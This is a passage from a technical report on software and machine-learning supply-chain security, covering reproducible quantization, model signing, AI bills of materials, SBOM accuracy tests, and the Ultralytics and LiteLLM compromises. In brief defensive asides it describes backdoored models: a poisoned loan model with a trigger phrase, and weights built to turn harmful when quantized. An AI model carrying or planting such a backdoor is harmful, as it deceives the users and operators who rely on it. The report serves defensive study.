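100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) =  100,000,000 − 100,000,000  =  0
```

Near 100 million, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart. In the second line, −99,999,999 falls between two of them and rounds to −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears.

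A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors. In some operations, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition can change from run to run, according to PyTorch's documentation. A different order can change how the result is rounded. The difference is usually tiny, but it can grow over thousands of training steps because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

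PyTorch can use deterministic versions of many operations, which always add numbers in the same order. According to its current documentation, these are "often slower" but can save developers time when debugging. In an older version, determinism is guaranteed only for a particular problem on one platform and one release of PyTorch. Changing the type or number of GPUs can still change how the sums are grouped, and so change the weights.

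To check a large language model this way, an outsider would need the same code, software versions and hardware, as well as the training data, which companies rarely publish. The check would also cost about as much as the original training.

### Repeating the last step

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, often about four, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Repeating it takes much less computing than repeating training. A model's developer may sign the original weights, but many people download a quantized file that somebody else made from them. If they could repeat the conversion and get the same bytes, they would know that the file came from the signed weights.

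*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded the full environment of the conversion program, such as its compiler and processor options, partly because GGUF has no field for this information. Only 19 gave the program's release number. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories, so in many cases an outsider could attempt the conversion.

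Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, using an x86 computer and an Arm computer:

| Information used | Identical on x86 | Identical on Arm |
|---|---|---|
| The model's description page | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the precision used for each part of the model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus one compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The publisher had kept some parts of the models at higher precision, but the description pages gave only a general label for the type of compression. Liu and Tsai could find these choices by reading the finished files.

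The compiler setting controls rounding. Some processors can calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The conversion program searches for the best scale for each small block of weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it chooses and therefore which weights it stores. In a separate test, turning off the one-step calculation made the two computers' results match for all four compression types. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

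One file matched on neither computer. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the file. Two other files failed to match only on Arm, where the program stored blocks of zeros using different codes for the same numbers.

The calibration data has to come from the publisher. It records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but it changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers that make up the quantized model.

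These differences are in the weights themselves, so a normalisation tool cannot remove them as it would a timestamp. A verifier could instead accept files that are nearly the same, but an attacker could then hide small changes in the weights. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding differences, and their statistical check also failed to detect a targeted change to the table that converts pieces of text into numbers. They therefore recommend exact comparison, and that publishers record the compiler settings and the hash of the calibration file.

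An exact match between two quantized files doesn't show that the original weights are safe, just as a matching rebuild doesn't show that the source code is safe. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. Everyone who repeats the conversion without tampering then gets the same harmful model file.

### What a signature on a model shows

Outsiders can seldom repeat a model's training, but developers can let them check that nobody has changed the trained weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest and signs it. A user first decides whose signatures to trust, then checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. The developer can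 hash portions of very large files separately so that several processors share the work.

Google (2025), with the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a free library for signing models. The library supports Sigstore and its public log. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises developers to monitor that log.

Meiklejohn and colleagues' diagram of the model supply chain keeps the same eight threats as for software packages, with training in place of the build and a model hub in place of the registry. A signature deals well with the later threats, such as an attacker replacing a model on the hub, but it does not help if the attacker got in before the developer signed. Google's promise that users can trust a signed model depends on nobody having compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI recommends signing immediately after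 training, because an insider could alter the weights before publication.

The signature also has to cover the files released with the weights. Language models come with templates that format a user's message before the model reads it, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these templates when the developer has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs blocks the attack, but many operators may never check. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model remains a manual step.

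A model's signature shows who released the file and that its bytes have not changed since. CoSAI accepts that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Suppose a company trains a model on data that an attacker has poisoned, so that the model approves any loan application containing a certain phrase. If the company doesn't notice and signs the model, every customer will get a backdoored model with a valid signature. A developer can add a signed statement that the model reached a certain score on a test, but that signature only shows who made the claim, so customers still have to trust the developer or run the test themselves.

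A signature on the weights also does not protect against a compromised dependency like the one Gao and colleagues built, which interferes with the running program and leaves the signed file unchanged.

### Recording how a model was trained

An SBOM for AI can include the hash of a weights file, as recommended in the G7 guidance, along with a description of the training. The reliability of that description depends on its source. The sample entry in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) records the SHA-256 hash of a model that predicts cancer risk, but identifies the training data only by a name, a version and a reference number. A reader can check the model file against the hash, but cannot tell from the entry whether someone has altered the training data.

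Several tools fill in SBOMs for AI automatically. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents one that collects settings and results from an experiment-tracking program and uses a language model to summarise code and documentation. In a trial on eight small projects, the tool produced 124 entries, of which the researchers rated 59% perfect and 32% good. Entries copied from structured records were the most reliable, while the language model sometimes invented details. Another tool, ALOHA, uses the information developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Neither tool monitors training, so if a developer has recorded the wrong dataset, the SBOM will repeat the mistake.

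*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform itself produce the record. A developer submits a model, a dataset and settings. The platform runs the training in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both the SBOM and an attestation linking the inputs to the outputs. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Those were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and hashing the data for a large language model would take much longer.

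The larger drawback is that developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only a few standard types of training in TensorFlow, which rules out most current AI research. Users also have to trust whoever runs the platform and guards its signing key.

Other systems rely on hardware for some of that trust. Atlas and Laminator use a protected area of the processor that can sign statements about the code it runs. AICert uses a security chip to link the settings and data hashes to the final weights, but it supports only fine-tuning in a container its makers have prepared. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems need special hardware, can tie users to one supplier, and depend on protections that researchers have broken before.

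*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed links between datasets, training code, that code's SBOM and the resulting weights. If a version of a training library later turned out to contain malicious code, a company could follow the links to every model it had trained with that version. Without the links, it might know which machines had installed the malicious version but not which models were trained on them.

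None of these records can show that the training data was safe. AIBoMGen checks that a dataset has the right format, so poisoned examples in that format pass. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* letting publishers prove properties of their datasets cryptographically, including whether a particular item was in the training data. A customer could then check for a particular poisoned file without seeing the rest of the dataset, but would need to know about that file first.

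## Tests of how complete and accurate bills of materials are

After an attack, a company can search its SBOMs for the malicious package, but the search finds only the systems whose SBOMs list it, and many SBOMs leave packages out. In a large test published in July 2026, even the best SBOM generator missed an average of a third of the dependencies in Python projects.

### How generators find components

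A generator is a program that produces an SBOM. Generators use four main methods:

- Reading declared dependencies. The generator reads the files in a source repository where developers list the packages they need.
- Inspecting an installed environment or a container, which is a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The generator reads the metadata that the installer left behind for each package.
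- Observing a build. The generator records what the build tools fetch and use, so it can notice a download that no file declares. It needs access to the build, which customers rarely have.
- Analysing binaries. The generator searches compiled files for readable text, embedded metadata and other traces of known libraries, as Safronov and colleagues describe. This works without the source code, but the generator often has to guess the version.

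*Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) reports that most SBOMs come from tools that examine software after the build but rely on package metadata.

The first two methods can give different lists for the same project. Suppose the developers of the invented service answers declare their dependencies in two files, one for the service and one for people who work on it:

```
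# requirements.txt
modelload>=2.0
webserve

# requirements-dev.txt
testrunner==3.1
```

On the server, pip installs only what the first file needs. An engineer once installed plotkit there by hand to draw a graph and then forgot about it.

| Package | List from the declared files | List from the server |
|---|---|---|
| modelload | 2.0 or later | 2.4.1 |
| webserve | No version | 5.2.0 |
| wordsplit | Missing | 1.0.3 |
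| testrunner | 3.1 | Missing |
| plotkit | Missing | 1.9.0 |

If an advisory then reports malicious code in wordsplit 1.0.3, a search of the first list finds nothing, because wordsplit is a transitive dependency that no file mentions, but the server's list contains it. If the malicious package were testrunner instead, only the declared files would show that the developers' laptops were at risk.

Some generators try to fill the gaps in the files that declare dependencies. *PIP-sbom*, introduced in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024), adds a pip command that resolves all the dependencies as an installation would and writes them to an SBOM. The result should match what pip would install that day, but a server set up a month earlier may have different versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*,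 warn that lists like this can create a false sense of security, because they show exact versions that the developers never pinned.

Other generators read the import statements in the code, which can also mislead because a package's import name may differ from its name on PyPI. For example, programs import the computer-vision package opencv-python as cv2.

Python also has several ways to declare dependencies. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) tested generators on projects with the same dependencies but different package managers. It recommends that generators improve their support for the newest configuration file, which is also Python's recommended one.

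### Comparing generators with a real installation

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tested how much lists made from repositories differ from what pip installs. They randomly sampled 200 projects from 1,000 of the most popular Python projects on GitHub. To get a reference list for each project, they installed its dependencies in a fresh environment and recorded every package and version that pip put there.

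They then ran four generators on the repositories: GitHub's built-in tool, Microsoft's SBOM Tool, Syft, and Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise led to the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. The first three columns below follow from the study's averages:

| Generator | Real dependencies missed | Listed components not in the reference | Wrong or missing version, among those found | Real dependencies found with the right version |
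|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 34% | 56% | 30% | About 46% |
| GitHub | 43% | 66% | 78% | About 12% |
| Syft | 66% | 87% | 69% | About 11% |
| Trivy | 68% | 80% | 73% | About 9% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it multiplies two averages, but it is the most important column after an attack. An advisory usually lists one bad version, and a search for that exact version would miss more than half of the affected projects even with the best of the four tools.

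Many SBOM entries lack a version because the project did not specify one. GitHub's SBOMs had 9,575 Python entries with no version. For 62% of them, the developers had listed the package in requirements.txt without a version. The other packages were not in that file. They may have been transitive dependencies, or GitHub may have found them in another file or in import statements.

If a bill of materials omits a component's version, readers also cannot tell which of the vulnerabilities listed for that component apply. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database for setuptools, a Python build tool, they found two vulnerabilities for version 77.0.3 and six when they left the version out.

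The figures for extra components probably overstate the problem. The reference list contains only what pip installs, whereas GitHub's SBOMs can also list the ready-made steps that a project uses in its automated workflows. These steps can matter for security even if they are not part of the finished program, as Trivy did for LiteLLM.

Syft and Trivy can also inspect containers and installed environments, which would give them more information than a bare repository. Their poor results in this test therefore do not show how well they would do on a running server.

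The results were better for languages whose projects record more about their dependencies. Every project in the study's JavaScript sample had a lock file. GitHub's tool found 87% of the dependencies and gave the right version for 90% of those. Syft found only 40% and Trivy 27%, so a lock file helps only if the generator makes full use of it.

### How the choice of reference list changes the results

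To test an SBOM, researchers have to decide what a correct one would contain, and they disagree. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes two approaches. Researchers can work out the true components of real projects, or they can build artificial projects whose components are known in advance. The second approach gives certain answers, but artificial projects may lack the complications that cause errors in real ones.

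Wang and colleagues used real projects and checked them by hand. For 100 small Python repositories, two researchers read the dependency files and every import statement, and agreed on a list of 660 dependencies. The researchers compared this list with the output of six generators:

| Generator | Usable SBOMs, out of 100 | Dependencies missed | Listed components not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
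| gh-sbom (GitHub) | 36 | 42% | 26% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 57% | 70% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 100 | 76% | 86% |
| ORT | 84 | 83% | 88% |
| Syft | 100 | 88% | 82% |
| ScanCode | 100 | 100% | Does not apply |

ScanCode found none of the 660 dependencies. Half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half listed only ScanCode. GitHub's tool did best, but it depends on a GitHub feature that many projects had turned off.

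Microsoft's tool did much worse here than in the test by Bhuiyan and colleagues. It gave the right version for 70% of the packages it found in their study, but its version score from Wang and colleagues was 11%. The studies used different tool versions and samples, and they defined a right answer differently. About three-quarters of the dependencies in the hand-checked list had no stated version, and for those, Wang and colleagues accepted only a blank. Bhuiyan and colleagues accepted only the version that pip had installed. Filling in a plausible version therefore tends to lower a generator's score in the study by Wang and colleagues and raise it in the other.

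A blank version entry accurately describes the repository. But a company checking whether it is running a malicious release needs to know the installed version, so the test against a real installation is a better guide for that company.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, blame the poor results of earlier studies on the files that researchers gave to the generators. When Zhou and colleagues gave Syft and Trivy lock files, both tools produced identical lists and made no errors in names or versions. The Python part of the test covered 65 lock files with 1,997 dependencies.

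It probably won't, because the reference list in their test was the lock file itself. The perfect score shows that both tools can copy a lock file correctly, but not that the file matches what a company has installed. Many Python projects also have no lock file, and Zhou and colleagues could automatically create one for only 42 of the 220 that lacked it. They attribute most of the failures to using a single package manager, Poetry, and suggest that developers choose a tool that suits each project. Their advice on lock files is still sound for a team that installs from its lock file, since the SBOM and the installation then have the same source.

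Wang and colleagues compared tools that generate bills of materials and found that, on average, two tools agreed on only about 10% of the packages in Python projects. A year later, newer releases of the same tools agreed on about 8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

The tools' results also changed from one release to the next. For Python projects, the 2024 and 2025 versions of a generator matched on 47% of packages on average. A company that updates its generator between two releases of its software may therefore see hundreds of changes in the SBOM when the software has barely changed, and a reviewer comparing the two SBOMs would have little chance of spotting a suspicious new package.

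Some of these differences come from unclear standards. SPDX and CycloneDX do not specify whether an SBOM must include transitive dependencies, or packages from every language a project uses. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, therefore separates tool errors from design choices and from different ways of writing the same thing. But a missing package causes users the same problem whatever the reason.

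### Libraries and files that no metadata declares

Even a perfect list of Python packages can leave out code that runs. Many wheels contain compiled libraries from other projects, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. Because pip records only Python packages, the reference lists in the tests above do not count these libraries, and the true rates of missed components are higher than the measured ones.

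*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains how the libraries get into Python packages. A Linux wheel has to work on many versions of Linux, so it may rely on only a short list of system libraries. If the package needs another library, a tool called auditwheel can copy it from the build machine into the wheel and change the package's compiled code to use that copy. About half of the packages that bundle libraries use auditwheel, and the others use their own scripts.

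The network analysis package igraph bundles a copy of libxml2, a library that reads XML files. The copy came from Red Hat's version of Linux and contained a known vulnerability. Installing igraph on Debian also installs this copy, and Debian's updates do not repair it because Debian's package manager has no record of it.

Only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI bundle such libraries, but 28% of PyPI packages depend on them directly or indirectly. Bundling can also spread malicious code. If a build machine had the backdoored version of xz, a package built there that used the xz library could have included the backdoored copy in its wheel.

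A library's name and main version number don't always show whether a copy is safe, because Linux distributions often repair an old version without changing that number. Debian 9 kept OpenSSL at 1.1.0l through eleven revisions, which fixed 25 vulnerabilities. An SBOM that listed only "OpenSSL 1.1.0l" would lead a scanner to report all 25, even if the wheel contained the repaired copy.

Alexopoulos and colleagues identify the exact copy by its contents. auditwheel changes some of a library's metadata but not its program code, so they compute a hash of the code and look it up in a database of Linux packages. If they find no match, they assume that the publisher built the library from source, and get the version from the library itself, often by calling one of its functions. In a test on 217 libraries, they identified 216 correctly. Across the whole set of packages, the method found the exact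 origin in 73% of cases, and in 95% of the cases where the library had a known vulnerability.

This method works well for finding accidental flaws, but it does not test for tampering. A library that an attacker had altered would also fail to match the database, and the tool would treat it as an ordinary build from source.

The simplest remedy is to record the library when the build tool copies it, while its origin is still known. PEP 770, a Python standard accepted in 2025, reserves a folder named sboms inside a wheel's metadata, where the publisher or the build tool can put SBOM files. pip installs them along with the package, and a generator can read them later. In the igraph case, such a file could list libxml2 and the exact Red Hat package it came from.

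PEP 770 does not require packages to include an SBOM, and an SBOM generator will find an included one only if it is programmed to check the folder that PEP 770 specifies. Reliable adoption figures are hard to find. Automatic support in auditwheel would cover about half of the packages that bundle libraries, but publishers who use their own scripts would have to add SBOMs themselves.

Bill-of-materials generators also miss software in containers. Reddypalle and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,500 public container images in which 51% contained software installed by hand, without a package manager. Well-known generators missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

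Darkfiles, a tool by Reddypalle and colleagues, lists every file in a container or package, removes those that package metadata accounts for, and picks out any of the rest that could affect security. In the container image for acme.sh, a program that obtains website certificates, it found a GitHub access token that anyone who downloaded the image could have used to add malicious code to the project's repository. In 57 plugins for Jenkins, a widely used build system, it found a bundled library whose version differed from the one declared.

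### Misleading a generator, and signing the result

An attacker can also cause these errors on purpose. A generator and an installer may read the same dependency file differently, and an attacker who knows the differences can write a file that makes the installer fetch a package the generator misses. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a research review, describes generators that rely on metadata as vulnerable to such "parser confusion" attacks.

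*Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) tested whether a malicious developer could hide a package, or give it a false version, by altering a project's dependency files before somebody else generates the SBOM. The attack worked on every tool tested except CycloneDX's generators for Maven (a Java build tool) and Cargo (Rust's package manager). The CycloneDX generator for Python also left out hashes for the dependencies, so a recipient could not have used those SBOMs to check the packages.

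Signing an SBOM does not ensure that it is complete or accurate. Suppose an insider at the company behind `answers` hides `wordsplit` from the SBOM generator. The generator produces a list without `wordsplit`, and the company signs it in good faith. The customer's signature check passes because the signature is computed from the SBOM's bytes, which have not changed since the company signed it. No step compares the list with the software, so the check would also miss errors caused by a fault in the generator.

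The customer has to examine the software to find the error. They can compute the hashes of its files, compare them with the SBOM, and look for files that no entry explains, as Darkfiles does. A second generator that uses a different method can also help. If it inspects the installed environment and finds wordsplit, the customer can ask the supplier why the signed list lacks it.

### SBOMs for models on Hugging Face

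SBOMs for AI have had fewer tests, and the largest test measured whether fields were filled in but did not check whether their contents were true. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started with records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated an SBOM for each model with an OWASP tool that also scores the SBOM's completeness out of 100.

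The average score was 54. No model scored below 46 or above 69. The results for individual fields varied far more:

| Field | Share of models with it filled in |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
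| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics | 0% |

The overall score is too generous. It gives 20 points for four fields, such as the file format and a serial number, that the generator fills in for every model. It also gives credit for a description if the field contains any text. Nearly every SBOM had a description, but only 211 had more than placeholder text.

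The zeros, however, probably understate what is documented. Model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face, often discuss intended use. If a field is empty for all 97,940 models, the generator most likely does not extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields appear.

Completeness still depends partly on publishers, because even a better generator could not recover information they never wrote down. Among models with both a linked paper and a declared dataset, 49% had their technical limitations recorded, compared with 7% of models with neither.

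For detecting tampering, the more serious problem is that the fields in the study include neither a hash of the weights, which the G7 guidance recommends, nor the model the developer started from. A model could get a perfect score even if the customer had no way to check whether someone has replaced the file.

Many of the 269 models with the highest completeness score were in GGUF, the compressed format whose conversions Liu and Tsai found poorly recorded. A high score therefore does not mean that an outsider could repeat the conversion.

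### Whether organisations use the SBOMs they receive

Surveys show that organisations intend to adopt SBOMs, but provide much less evidence of how organisations use them. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy. This figure combines organisations that already have SBOMs with those that only plan to have them, and an organisation can have a strategy for producing SBOMs without ever searching those it receives.

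*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum report in which 54% of large organisations named poor visibility into dependencies as a key cause of major cyber incidents. This is evidence that organisations need better visibility, but it does not show that the SBOMs they now receive would provide it.

Critics fear that SBOMs will become compliance paperwork that suppliers produce because a contract requires it and customers file away. The US budget office made a similar complaint in January 2026, when it withdrew its earlier rules because they put compliance ahead of security. The test results give this criticism some support, because a supplier can fill in the required fields with a list that misses most of the dependencies. Reddypalle and colleagues point out that the supplier can then blame the tool that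 generated the list, because regulators have set no standard of accuracy that suppliers must meet.

Customers who do use SBOMs may find the results unhelpful. Zhou and colleagues gave accurate SBOMs for 16 projects to two vulnerability scanners and checked the alerts by hand. Of the 113 alerts, 104 (92%) were false. In most of these cases, the project contained the vulnerable package but never called the vulnerable function. Analysing which functions each project called removed 62% of the false alerts. The sample was small, but at that rate of false alerts, a team would have good reason to stop reading them.

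This objection is much weaker for malicious packages, because their code can run even if the program calls none of their functions. If a correct SBOM lists a malicious release, the resulting alert deserves attention.

Supporters reply that an SBOM shortens the search after an incident. In December 2021, companies had to find every copy of Log4j, a Java logging library with a severe vulnerability known as Log4Shell. Zhang and colleagues report that Log4j was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. With a searchable list of components, many companies could have looked up where they used Log4j instead of asking each team and supplier.

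The argument is reasonable, but nobody appears to have timed the same search with and without SBOMs. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in React, a widely used JavaScript framework, in December 2025, many companies again struggled to find out which systems contained it. According to Reddypalle and colleagues, there was still no established automated way to confirm or rule out a dependency with confidence.

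The accuracy tests give a rough idea of how many systems a search would find. Suppose 100 Python systems contain wordsplit 1.0.3, and their SBOMs are as accurate as those in the test by Bhuiyan and colleagues. If Microsoft's tool generated the SBOMs, a search for the exact version would find about 46 of the systems, and a search for the name alone would find about 66. With Syft, the numbers would be about 11 and 34. Finding even 46 systems within minutes would be a useful start, because engineers could isolate them and replace their keys at once.

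The company should therefore search by name first and then check the version on each machine. It should also inspect the systems the search did not return, which could include a third or more of those affected. SBOMs made from the installed environment, or from the lock file the installer used, should leave fewer affected systems to find by inspection.

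## Compromised releases of machine-learning packages, case by case

Since late 2024, attackers have taken over legitimate AI packages. Reports on these compromises record how long they went unnoticed, how many copies were distributed in that time and, in most cases, whether the public source code was clean.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

On 4 December 2024, attackers got malicious code into version 8.3.41 of ultralytics, a package for detecting objects in images, through the project's own release workflow. Some of the project's automation ran whenever an outsider proposed a change, and the attackers used it to poison the cache that the release build drew on. The added code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. PyPI now advises projects to avoid workflows that an attacker can trigger.

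A user noticed that the package did not match the repository and reported this on the project's GitHub page. The maintainers removed version 8.3.41 after it had been online for about 12 hours. They released 8.3.42 as a replacement, but its build used the same cache, so it was malicious too. It stayed online for about an hour. On 7 December the attackers published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

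Provenance attestations helped investigators work out how the attackers got in each time. The project used trusted publishing, and versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations that identified its real repository and workflow. This suggested a fault in the workflow rather than a stolen password. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and the repository showed no matching activity. The attackers had uploaded them with an old PyPI key that the project had failed to revoke when it switched to trusted publishing.

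A user who required a valid attestation would have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 but rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. A clean rebuild would have exposed the first two. A lock file made before 4 December would have kept out all four versions.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, the security scanner that can also generate SBOMs. Attackers had put credential-stealing code into official Trivy releases, and LiteLLM's automated workflow ran the scanner without pinning its version. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, the compromised copy could apparently read the environment variables where the workflow kept its keys.

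Any project that generates SBOMs during its builds takes a similar risk if the generator can read the project's upload keys. LiteLLM could have kept the malicious copy out by pinning Trivy's version and hash before the attack. It could also have run the scanner in a separate job with no access to keys. An SBOM for the LiteLLM package would probably not have revealed the problem, because the project uses Trivy as a tool and doesn't include it in the package.

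On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious code looked for environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

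#### How long the releases were online

LiteLLM says the compromised code was available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible because it counted more than 119,000 downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions combined.

The difference affects the clean-up because LiteLLM's page includes scripts that search automated build logs for the two bad versions, by default only in jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. If the releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes from 10:39, they stayed online until about 13:11. A company that changed only the date in the script could have missed jobs from the last 27 minutes. LiteLLM is more cautious in its written advice, where it tells anyone who installed the package before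 16:00 to check.

#### How people found it

The attackers exposed themselves by mistake. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes a bug that made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. An advisory published by Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the attack. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the releases 1 hour and 12 minutes after that first report.

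Without the bug, the malicious releases might have stayed online much longer. The same campaign also compromised telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service. Its malicious release was online for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

#### Clean source, malicious package

LiteLLM reports that nobody pushed malicious code to the main branch and that users who installed from GitHub were safe. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that anyone who audited only the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

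The March attack is therefore a clear case for comparing packages with their source. The differences would have been easy to interpret, because one release had a new startup file and both releases had altered code in the proxy server, the part of LiteLLM that handles requests to AI providers.

LiteLLM later made this kind of comparison itself, checking older releases against their commits. It published the results for 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images, with the hash and commit for each, and all 40 matched. The project compared contents and knew which commit to use, and it got none of the false alarms that are common in rebuilding generally. An outsider would have had more trouble, since Dietrich and White's two rebuild tools each failed on a later LiteLLM release.

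#### Lock files, inventories and attestations

The attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, because the project had pinned the versions of the packages inside it. Developers who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also unaffected.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. The project warns that agent frameworks and other AI tools could bring it in as a transitive dependency. An SBOM that listed transitive dependencies would have helped these users after the disclosure, provided someone had generated it from the system that installed the compromised version.

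That condition is hard to meet for automated builds. A build machine may exist for a few minutes, install the latest LiteLLM, run some tests and be deleted. The malware could steal the machine's keys in that time, yet an SBOM of the finished product might never mention LiteLLM. This is why LiteLLM's scripts search build logs. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines.

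Attestations would have given users little warning of the March attack on LiteLLM. PyPI points out that a missing attestation can reveal an upload made outside a project's usual workflow, but LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so its earlier releases probably had no attestations either.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March compromise. In *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, Park (2026) lists a separate release repository, trusted publishing and signed container images among the new protections. These protections were in place when attackers published another malicious version in October.

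Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the project's account of the attack, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) adds exact times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A developer accidentally publishes the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. LiteLLM removes the file but does not revoke the key. |
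| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token with an owner's powers over all the project's repositories. |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker runs workflows that steal two engineers' tokens, then deletes the records of the runs. |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protections and changes where the pipeline gets its source. |
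| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | It publishes container images. |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the malicious release. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images from Docker Hub, a public registry for containers. |

The attacker tried to change the release repository through the normal approval process. When that failed, they used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions. Releases also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The project had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release with one engineer's token and approve it with another's. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the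 owner's token anyway.

The attack left signs well before the release. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, reported that Socket had uncovered the workflows of 10 October. SBOMs and rebuilds could not have caught this stage, because they examine packages and the attacker had not yet published one. Revoking one key in May would have blocked this route into the project.

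#### Whether the malicious code was in the repository

The attacker created a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen different from the official BerriAI/litellm, and made the pipeline build from it. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found no public commit containing the malicious files in the official repository.

Singh's company, SafeDep, used hashes to compare every file in the release's source distribution with the project's history. The official tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose configuration file gave the version as 1.108.0. The source distribution was closer to a commit made nearly two hours later, but differed from it in five files. Four of those differences also appeared in earlier, legitimate LiteLLM releases. The fifth was an extra line in the build configuration that made the build tool include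 the attacker's folder.

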